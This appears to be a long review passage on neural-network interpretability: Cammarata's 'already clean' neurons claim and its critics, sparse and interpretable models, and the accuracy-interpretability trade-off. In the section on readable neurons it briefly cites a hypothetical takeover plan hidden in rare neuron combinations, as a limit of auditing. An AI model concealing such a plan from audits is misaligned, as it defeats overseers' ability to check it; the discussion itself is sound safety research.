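### Cats, cars and the letter V

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay of 15 October 2026, Cammarata, now at the startup Goodfire, rejected the standard reading of the neuron that he had helped make famous. He argues that the neuron responds to a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability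 Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it fires for the nose of a bullet train and that round shapes inhibit it. The same article says the essay was revised on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V as their common feature.

The new pictures are the strongest part of this argument. *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes an invented neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships, which seem unrelated until one notices that Italy produces them all. The example is meant to support Cammarata, but it also shows that people can often find something in common among the things that activate a neuron once they have seen the list. "V shape" gives a reason to expect a response to a pool table, which "cats or cars" does not, and it also explains why a rounder dog's face has no effect.

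Cammarata also withdraws the example that first introduced superposition to many readers. *Zoom In* presented a circuit (a group of neurons and the connections between them) in which a car feature appeared to spread into several dog neurons. He and Olah had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from those neurons. He now says that nothing in the network does this, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another circuit of that kind.

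Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" instead of superposition. In this account, a neuron first learns one pattern during training and then adds others that build on it. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who sees only the trained neuron might think it detects a mixture of unrelated patterns. *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the essay, quotes another case, a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words.

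The two accounts give different reasons why things share a neuron. Under superposition, unrelated features share one because they seldom occur together, while under recursive generalization, things share one because they are related, even if the relation isn't obvious. A smaller network should therefore pack more unrelated things into each neuron if superposition is right, but have neurons with broader meanings if recursive generalization is right.

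Cammarata reports the second pattern. He trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. Where a large version had neurons for many specific kinds of car, a small one might have a single neuron for cars. The last layer of the original network had almost no interpretable neurons, and he attributes this to its architecture. When the architecture was changed to help deep layers learn, with the same size and training data, he judges 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. There was earlier evidence that architecture matters. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an activation function that raised from 35% to 60% the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis. However, it may have done so partly by hiding other features, which made some of the hard cases harder.

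This is a serious challenge to superposition as an explanation of InceptionV1. The arithmetic of the three-feature example still shows that superposition can be beneficial. Whether large language models rely on superposition is a separate question, and Cammarata's evidence about them consists mainly of counts.

### What the percentages count

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. The neuron passes one weighted sum through a function that resembles a smooth ReLU and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. The product can be strongly positive or negative, and the two signs push the rest of the model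 in opposite directions.

It is reasonable to describe a neuron's positive and negative poles separately, but this raises the count of units with a single meaning. In the three-feature example, the first neuron is positive for feature 1 and negative for features 2 and 3, while the second is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3. Three of the four poles have a single meaning, although neither neuron does. That network is in superposition by construction, so a high share of single-meaning poles does not by itself rule out superposition.

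The essay's main contrast is with a 2023 result from a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, which found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable "by our most generous measure". The project studied GPT-2 XL, a language model with 307,200 neurons. A newer model, GPT-4, wrote a short explanation of each neuron and then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on other text, word by word. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanation captured more than half of the variance in the activations for 5,203 neurons, which matches the 1.7% figure.

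A closer comparison uses the same model. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with current AI tools, now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. Chance has little effect on this result, since the sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way. The counting of poles also has little effect, because the neurons' activations rarely fall far below zero, but the standard for judging neurons has changed.

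| Source of the figure | Model | What had to be true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Anthropic's SoLU* | Transformer with ordinary neurons | A person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 35% of neurons |
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | A written explanation predicts over half of the variance | 1.7% of neurons |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | The neuron has one main meaning | about 70% of 500 neurons |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | The pole has one main job | about 90% of poles |

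A neuron can pass the newer standard and fail the older one. If GPT-4 had explained the "pr" neuron as "words beginning with pr", it would have given the neuron's main meaning but missed the Bengali and the encoded addresses, and it would not have indicated how strongly the neuron fires for each word. The 2023 score therefore depended on the neuron's clarity, the explainer's skill and the explanation's precision. Mowshowitz, who thinks highly of the essay, also writes that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

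Cammarata explains in a note that the figures are rough, because the share depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what one counts as "one thing". For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. He included a number because early reviewers felt unanchored without one.

### Stricter tests

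*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion, followed on 10 November 2026. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them. In the first test, an ablation, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. So the model depends mostly on strong activations, which are also the easiest for people to describe.

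They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one with a much larger causal effect than the others. Some were genuinely polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

The last group of tests is closest to the 2023 method because it checks whether a written description predicts what a neuron does. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and described them. A separate model then used the descriptions to distinguish passages in which a neuron fired from random text, with 95% accuracy. This comparison is lenient, because few random passages are about any given topic. The description "chemistry" would probably pass even if the neuron fired only for acids.

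In simulation, which is harder, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by ablating the neuron. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These results are much better grounds for optimism than the 90% figure, although they mainly concern the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's activations.

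Work from outside Goodfire supports part of this. Months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely using neurons as using the features of sparse autoencoders. This removes one reason to prefer autoencoders. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error.

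*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about who wrote the Gospels. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is polysemantic, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, once for the program John the Ripper and once for the writer of the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

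Whether the "John" neuron has one meaning depends on what people want to know. "Adds John" is enough to predict its effect on the output, but predicting when it will fire requires a list of Johns. Cammarata goes further in a passage quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown*. He compares neurons to control flow, the part of a program that decides which steps run next, and calls monosemanticity (having one meaning) "almost the wrong question".

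### From readable neurons to an understood network

Nanda found the essay interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports his objection that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The companion paper partly answers this, because a prediction of a neuron's activations can be proved wrong in a way that a judgement about its "one main job" cannot.

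His second concern is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. The later results do less to address this concern. In an example that Hindustan Times attributes to him, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is fanciful, but a description of a neuron's main function does leave out its rare combinations with other neurons. Average scores can also hide rare behaviour. If ablating the weak activations ruined the model's answers to one question in ten thousand, the average loss would hardly change.

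*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, includes two harsher replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it does not make the underlying problems any easier. His criticism was fair, since the essay described its own audits as preliminary, but it applies less to the experiments published in November. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

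Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because labeling each neuron doesn't explain what the neurons do together. In the two-unit network, changing the weight on h2 from −2 to −1 turns "exactly one" into "at least one" without changing what h1 and h2 mean. Someone who knew only the labels could not tell which function the network computes. ARC's researchers had a similar problem with their 432-parameter network, which they could only partly interpret.

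Cammarata expects this step to become easier as more neurons are labelled, since each explanation constrains its neighbours, as in a crossword. He calls the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs "highly speculative". The number of neurons involved is an obstacle. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) ran a version of the companion paper's ablation test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each one needs per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The Goodfire researchers also left one expert, which is always active, out of their ablation. Including it raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%.

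Readable neurons would therefore be a large but limited gain. An expert could inspect a network part by part, which would make it more intelligible, in Zerilli's terms, but not fathomable. Even if the 286,000 neurons that matter for a single token all had perfect labels, a person reading one label per second without a break would need more than three days to read them, before considering how the neurons interact.

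## Whether accuracy has to be paid for with interpretability

When a network is too large to follow even with every neuron labelled, a developer can train a simpler model in its place. The usual objection is that the simpler model will predict worse. To state this trade-off claim precisely, let F be all the models a developer could use for a task, and let S be the ones among them that people can read. The price of interpretability is then

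gap = best accuracy in F − best accuracy in S

Every model in S is also in F, so the gap is never negative. The trade-off claim is that the gap is usually large enough to matter.

The size of the gap depends on the task and on which models count as readable. For the "exactly one" task that the two-unit network solves, the best possible accuracy is 75% if S contains only weighted sums with a cut-off. One rule that reaches 75% is "at least one", which is wrong only when both inputs are on. The gap is then 25 percentage points. If S also includes decision trees that make two tests, one of those trees solves the task and the gap is zero.

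Nobody can directly measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring a model to be interpretable, because training doesn't always find the best model, interpretable or not. In practice, people compare trained models, which can make the loss look larger or smaller than it is, or even make interpretability appear to improve accuracy.

### Breiman's dilemma and Gunning's chart

The statistician Leo Breiman argued that accuracy conflicts with simplicity in "The Two Cultures" (2001). Rudin (2025) quotes the paper at length in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. One culture assumes that a particular process, often a linear one, generated the data, and draws conclusions from the fitted coefficients. The other judges a model only by how well it predicts. Breiman preferred the second culture but thought that it had to give up simplicity. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma: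 "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, which he invented, predict better, but nobody can interpret them.

Nautilus describes a 2016 talk in which David Gunning, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, charted the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. His chart placed deep networks at one end, as the least understandable of modern methods, and decision trees at the other. The same article describes how Dmitry Malioutov of IBM built a neural network for an insurance company but could not explain it to the client, so he also offered a less accurate set of readable rules. The insurer chose the rules, although every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it.

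Neither example shows how large the gap is. A chart ranking types of model gives no figure for any particular task, and Malioutov's experience concerns two models, not the best of each type.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, had already reported the opposite experience in a published comment on Breiman's paper. His models with 27 to 36 inputs all performed equally well on test data. Adding interactions between inputs did not improve a simple scorecard, which also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built from the same data. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

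### A simple model among many good ones

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 article that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Her 2025 essay on Breiman sets out why an interpretable model of equal accuracy should often exist. It starts from what Breiman called the Rashomon effect: for many datasets, a great many different models predict about equally well. We can write this group of models, the Rashomon set, as

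R = { f in F : loss(f) ≤ lowest loss in F + θ }

where θ is a small tolerance. Its members may rely on quite different inputs.

Rudin attributes the effect to noise. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, so no model comes close to perfect prediction. Noise also makes the loss vary more from one sample to the next, so a complex model that fits one sample may do badly on another. Analysts respond by choosing from a simpler class of models, a larger share of which are about equally good.

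The argument also depends on simple functions being able to approximate complex ones. A good polynomial of degree p has many neighbours that are almost as good, and a large enough neighbourhood includes smoother polynomials of a lower degree. A large Rashomon set can contain such neighbourhoods, so it probably includes some simple models. Rudin concludes that a large Rashomon effect and a large gap generally don't occur together.

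Suppose that the four inputs in the "exactly one" task are equally common and that each label is wrong with probability q. The rule "exactly one" then matches the label with probability 1 − q, and the rule "at least one" matches it with probability 0.75 − 0.5q.

| Wrong labels | Accuracy of "exactly one" | Accuracy of "at least one" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 75% | 25 points |
| 20% | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
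| 40% | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

With 40% of labels wrong, a test on 100 cases would often fail to distinguish the two rules, because the sampling error of the difference is also about 5 points. Noise therefore makes the gap smaller and harder to detect but doesn't eliminate it, and a bank with a million loans would still notice a 5-point difference.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument, because having many good models does not guarantee that any of them is readable. Without noise, infinitely many networks get all four answers right, including the counting network and the comparing network. None of them is a weighted sum, so someone who can only read weighted sums cannot read any of them. The argument needs at least one good model to be close to the readable class, which depends on how rich that class is.

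Rudin's class is fairly rich. She counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which includes small decision trees and generalised additive models. An additive model has the form

score = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

where each f is a curve that anyone can plot and inspect. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In predictions of reoffending, for example, the risk should fall with age and then level off, which a curve can follow and a straight line cannot. Rudin suspects that Breiman saw a trade-off because the simple models he had in mind were linear ones and trees grown by CART, his algorithm from 1984. CART relies on rules of thumb for splitting and pruning and can miss a better tree. Today's computers can search for accurate small trees in seconds or minutes.

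Additive models still cannot represent interactions. In the "exactly one" task, each curve has only two points, one for 0 and one for 1, so the model is no more powerful than a weighted sum and cannot exceed 75% accuracy.

The argument also doesn't cover the tasks for which deep networks are best known. Rudin concedes that complex networks dominate both vision and language, and writes that problems in vision are not noisy, since a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. But the lack of noise may not be why complex networks do better. The next word of a text is rarely certain from the words before it, yet large networks predict it far better than simple models do. A likelier reason is that the meaning of a word or a pixel depends on many others, so a model that treats their contributions separately doesn't come close to a good one.

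### Close in decisions or close in scores

Whether a model of one kind can approximate a model of another also depends on what counts as close. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, studies how well networks with a single hidden layer can imitate a decision tree. Suppose a tree has one input and outputs 1 if x is above 0 and 0 otherwise. A network of two ReLU units can replace the sudden jump with a ramp of width ε:

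r(x) = (ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ε)) / ε

Kumar measures the complexity of such a function, which for a ramp is the total size of its changes in slope. The slope rises from 0 to 1/ε and later falls back to 0, so the total is 2/ε. A ramp with ε = 1 has complexity 2, and a steeper one with ε = 0.01 has complexity 200. The tree's jump corresponds to ε = 0 and has infinite complexity.

A developer who needs only a yes or no can avoid this problem. The rule "yes if r(x) is above 0" gives exactly the tree's answers, however gentle the ramp. Kumar proves that with many inputs, a smooth score of finite complexity and a fixed cut-off can still reproduce the tree's decision for a box-shaped region exactly. The problem appears when the score itself must stay close to 0 outside the region and close to 1 inside it. With more than one input, the complexity can then be infinite even after each of the tree's jumps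 is replaced with a ramp. Blurring the whole function makes the complexity finite, but Kumar's bound on it grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

So the decisions need not lose accuracy even where a simple score and a precise one really do conflict. The theorems don't imply that trees predict worse than networks. They also apply only to shallow networks, and their stand-in for interpretability is geometric simplicity, which is much narrower than what most people mean by interpretability.

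### Comparisons on tabular data

Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of noisy data about people. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, a modern additive model, against nine alternatives, including boosted trees, an ordinary neural network and large networks pretrained for tabular data. In the main comparison, the additive model scored 0.8430, the ordinary network 0.8432, the boosted-tree model CatBoost 0.8439 and the best pretrained network 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance to disregard differences below 0.005, and the additive model was within that margin of every competitor. The test set contained 88,413 people, so a small sample does not explain the near-tie. The additive model took a tenth of a second to score them all, compared with about 19 minutes for the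 best pretrained network.

The results for seven datasets in *XNNTab* (2025) are less favourable to simple models. They use a measure that balances false alarms against missed cases and has a maximum of 1. On five datasets, the better of two simple models (a logistic regression and a decision tree) came within 0.05 of the best black box. On the other two, it fell behind by about 0.10 and 0.19, with the larger gap coming from scores of 0.448 and 0.638. The comparison didn't include an additive model with curves, which might have done better.

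It did include XNNTab, a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to obtain readable features. On the dataset with the largest gap, XNNTab scored 0.634, nearly closing it. Its developers class it as fully interpretable, but others may disagree, given the doubts about whether autoencoder features match what a network computes. If XNNTab is not counted as interpretable, the gap on that dataset is still 0.19.

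Rudin's explanation of why Breiman saw a trade-off has some support in a much larger benchmark. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods for predicting quantities on 137 datasets, and seven for yes-or-no predictions on another 79. All the methods were interpretable, so the study doesn't measure how they compare with black boxes, but it shows how much interpretable models differ in accuracy. Explainable boosting machines were the best at predicting quantities, and linear models were among the worst. Anyone who tries only linear models will therefore overestimate how much accuracy they must give up for interpretability.

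For yes-or-no predictions, the differences were smaller. The boosting machines had a slight lead and Naive Bayes did poorly, but the other methods' results overlapped. The researchers also tried to use a dataset's properties, such as its size or class balance, to predict which method would perform best. This worked for predicting quantities but not for yes-or-no questions, so for those a developer mostly has to try several methods.

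Billa and colleagues' results for decision trees fit Rudin's account less well. One method searches for the best possible small tree instead of choosing one split at a time. It took about a hundred times as long as the ordinary method, and its trees were smaller and so easier to read, but they predicted slightly worse. The researchers also kept the ordinary trees from growing very large by limiting each path to six splits.

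All of these comparisons use held-out data, which can be misleading. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the best-known case in 2015, and Nautilus retells it. A team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk of complications and could be treated as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method the team tried. Another method produced readable rules, and one advised doctors to send home patients who also had asthma, although asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous.

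The rule described a real pattern in the records. The hospital sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they almost never developed severe complications. Caruana and colleagues were certain that the networks had learned the same pattern, but it would have been hard to find in them. Held-out records from the same hospital reflect the same policy, so a model is more accurate on them if it treats asthma as lowering risk. Correcting the mistake would make the model safer but lower its measured accuracy. The networks' higher accuracy on those records is therefore weak evidence that they were the better choice for deciding whom to send home. With an additive model, a doctor could look at the term for asthma, see that it lowers the predicted risk, and change it without altering the other terms.

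### Human tests of larger vision models

Rudin accepts that complex networks are more accurate for pictures and text, but some accurate networks may still be easier to understand than others. One hope was that larger networks would be easier to understand, because they have more units and so might need less superposition.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on people. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then had to say which of two new pictures activated it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks, which ranged in size from GoogLeNet (the original InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to a network with 89 million.

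Participants were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, even though the networks' accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. They did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. Participants scored lower when the reference pictures were synthetic images made to excite a unit instead of photographs, and those scores tended to fall as network accuracy rose.

With photographs, then, an extra 25 points of accuracy did not make units clearly harder or easier to understand. But the 80% score overstates how well people understood the units in all of the networks, because the new pictures were the most extreme examples in the whole collection. In a follow-up with two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme pictures, from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, and scores dropped sharply because people had learned what activates a unit most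 but not how it behaves in general.

Later work partly supports this. Cammarata's versions of InceptionV1 also suggest that size matters little, but he saw a large effect from changing the architecture, where Zimmermann and colleagues saw little. The 2023 study is stronger evidence because it measured how well strangers could predict a unit's behaviour, while Cammarata relied on his own judgement.

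Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that accurate models aren't automatically interpretable and that developers would have to train for interpretability. Several groups have since done so.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on children's stories. In their main model, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at a time, which pushes each neuron to specialise. They tested neurons much as Zimmermann and colleagues had, but with an AI model in place of people. The AI model described a neuron from the texts that activate it most, then used the description to pick out other texts that activate it. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% of the time for an ordinary model with the same loss, compared with 50% for guessing.

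The sparse model had no worse a loss, but it had eight times as many neurons per layer. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and fitted a formula for the loss,

loss ≈ 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is proportional to the number of neurons in a layer and K is the number that can be active. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%. A layer about 2.3 times as wide makes up for this. If the formula held for large models, the price of interpretable neurons would be moderate, but these models have only five layers and were trained on very simple text.

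### Networks with few connections

Making neurons readable solves only part of the problem, because the difficulty lies largely in how they interact. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI therefore limited the connections between neurons. They trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

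They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the matching quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it, holding everything outside the circuit at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense (ordinary) model with a similar overall loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the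 signal and cause mistakes. The prediction was correct, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes. A successful prediction is better evidence of understanding than a small circuit.

Whether these experiments reveal a trade-off depends on what one holds fixed.

| Comparison | Overall loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Same total number of weights, more of them zero | Worse | Smaller |
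| Same number of nonzero weights, in a wider model | Better | Smaller |
| Sparse and dense models chosen for similar loss | Similar | About 16 times smaller in the sparse model |

A developer with unlimited computing power could therefore have a more readable model without losing accuracy. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use, so a developer with a fixed budget gets a much weaker model. Gao and colleagues think that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the need to train special models a downside that the team accepted because it makes the circuits so clean.

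The small circuits may also be less informative than they look, because the search that finds them can apparently assemble a circuit for behaviour the model doesn't have. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with three language tasks and found clearly smaller circuits in sparse models on two of them. Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No sensible model does this, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

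In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences about a man and a woman, where choosing the opposite of the second person's gender works equally well. On sentences about two men or two women, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it must have used the first name. Many of the circuits were almost always wrong on these sentences, which shows that they had followed a different rule from the model's on the original ones. Drori attributes this to the search method, not sparse training, and notes that setting deleted nodes to zero may have made the problem worse. Gao and colleagues set them to their averages.

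*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) avoids this problem by studying single weights instead of searching for circuits. The researchers delete a weight and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change. An AI model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies. If the rule is good, this undoes most of the damage, while restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply undoes very little.

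| Model | Weights whose rule worked on the original text | Weights whose rule worked reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The drop from the first column to the second is a reason to distrust explanations that nobody has tested on new data, especially for dense models, where almost none survive. The advantage of sparse models is large and remained when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim changed the AI model and the pass mark. Some of it may come from comparing the models weight by weight, because a dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so deleting any one of them has less effect. Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. The rules describe only when a weight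 matters, not what it does. They can refer only to nearby words, so a weight that responds to a topic would fail the test even if its role were simple.

### Avoiding the cost of sparse training

Removing weights from a finished network would take much less compute than training a sparse one. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) deleted 70% or 90% of an image classifier's weights, then retrained it briefly to recover its accuracy. For each of 100 categories, Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could reproduce the network's own decisions to the same standard. In the original network, a circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes on average. In the pruned networks the circuits were no smaller, and most were slightly larger, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. The network with 90% of its weights removed also lost about 20 points of accuracy.

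Fewer connections did not help here, although one would expect them to if interaction makes networks opaque. Zhang's circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because the whole network had fewer. The results may differ from those of Gao and colleagues because Gao's models had to develop with sparse connections from early in training. The degree of sparsity may also matter, since Gao's sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000 and Zhang's kept at least one in ten.

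Two other approaches leave the accurate dense model as it is. Zhang describes work by Yan and colleagues, who rewrote a trained model's weights as products of sparse matrices and found smaller circuits that were equally faithful. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a test on a different task.

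Both approaches would require extra analysis once per model instead of reducing its accuracy. But they also bring back the risk of an unfaithful explanation, and they don't solve the problem of size. In their November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues report that it is still hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time.

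## Understanding models in order to make them more accurate

Developers who want a sparse transformer need extra computing power to train it. Studying an ordinary network after training might instead help them build a more accurate one. People who advise pursuing accuracy and understanding together hope for this benefit, but their advice mixes three claims: that accuracy cannot improve much without understanding, that understanding isn't necessary but often helps, and that the two kinds of work should share methods, staff and even training runs. Someone could accept that understanding helps and still want the people who check a model to work separately from the people who improve it.

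### Whether progress needs understanding

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) made the best-known case against the need for understanding. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most researchers had been trying to encode an understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In each field, built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from methods that could use more computation as it became cheaper.

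Large language models fit this pattern, since even the most capable ones are still largely unexplained. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want interpretability to have more influence, but they too accept that scaling has been remarkably successful and that network design improves largely through trial and error. So accuracy gains do not require an explanation of the trained network.

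Sutton, however, objects specifically to researchers building their own ideas about chess or vision into a system. Someone who finds and fixes a wasted part of a network's first layer has not built in any ideas about what a cat looks like. Sutton's remark about time does apply to interpretability. He writes that using human knowledge and using computation need not conflict in principle, but that time spent on one is time not spent on the other.

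Engineers also routinely use partial understanding. Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in a picture. This design reflects the fact that a cat looks much the same in the left corner of a picture as in the right. Orgad and colleagues give an example from the study of trained networks, where researchers found that transformers contain "induction heads", which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. These heads help a model pick up patterns from its prompt. State-space models, a rival design that compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size memory, had no such mechanism. According to Orgad and colleagues, this directly influenced the design of Mamba, a state-space model that selects what to store based on the input.

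This reply is right about engineers, though it supports a weaker claim. Partial knowledge narrows the search for a better design, but a developer with enough computing power may be able to search more widely instead.

### Redesigning AlexNet's first layers

Whether understanding helps is harder to judge, because an improvement that follows a diagnosis may not have depended on it. Orgad and colleagues usefully define an action as a decision that people make in response to an insight and would not have made otherwise.

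An early test case is AlexNet, the image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, argued that without understanding how models work, researchers can improve them only by trial and error. To see what a unit responds to, they kept its activation, set all the others in that layer to zero and ran the network's operations backwards, layer by layer, down to the pixels. Some steps have no exact inverse. Pooling, for instance, keeps only the largest value in each small region, so they recorded where each maximum had been and put it back there. This produced a picture of the pattern that caused the activation.

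AlexNet's first layer had filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few for anything in between. Its second layer showed aliasing, which is false patterns caused by sampling an image too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus traced the aliasing to the first layer's stride of 4, which meant that its filters moved across the picture four pixels at a time. They reduced the stride to 2 and shrank the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7. The top-5 error, the share of pictures whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses, fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

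The diagnosis pointed to two settings among many, and changing them helped, but it may not be responsible for the whole 1.6-point improvement. The new network also had dense connections in three middle layers where AlexNet had sparse ones, which AlexNet used only because it was split across two graphics chips. Halving the stride also made the network do more computation on each picture, because it applied the filters at about four times as many positions. Zeiler and Fergus reported no results for other strides or filter sizes, which would have shown whether other choices worked as well.

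They also changed the widths of other layers without any diagnosis. Widening the three middle layers lowered the error further, from 16.5% to 16.0%, while widening the two after them as well raised it to 16.9%. Trial and error therefore also lowered the error, though by less.

### Registers in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and represents each patch by a token, a list of numbers that every layer updates. An extra class token collects information about the whole picture. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) begins with the puzzle of why DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabelled pictures, did well on most tasks but badly with LOST, a method that uses a network's features to locate objects without labels. Its predecessor, DINO, had worked well with LOST.

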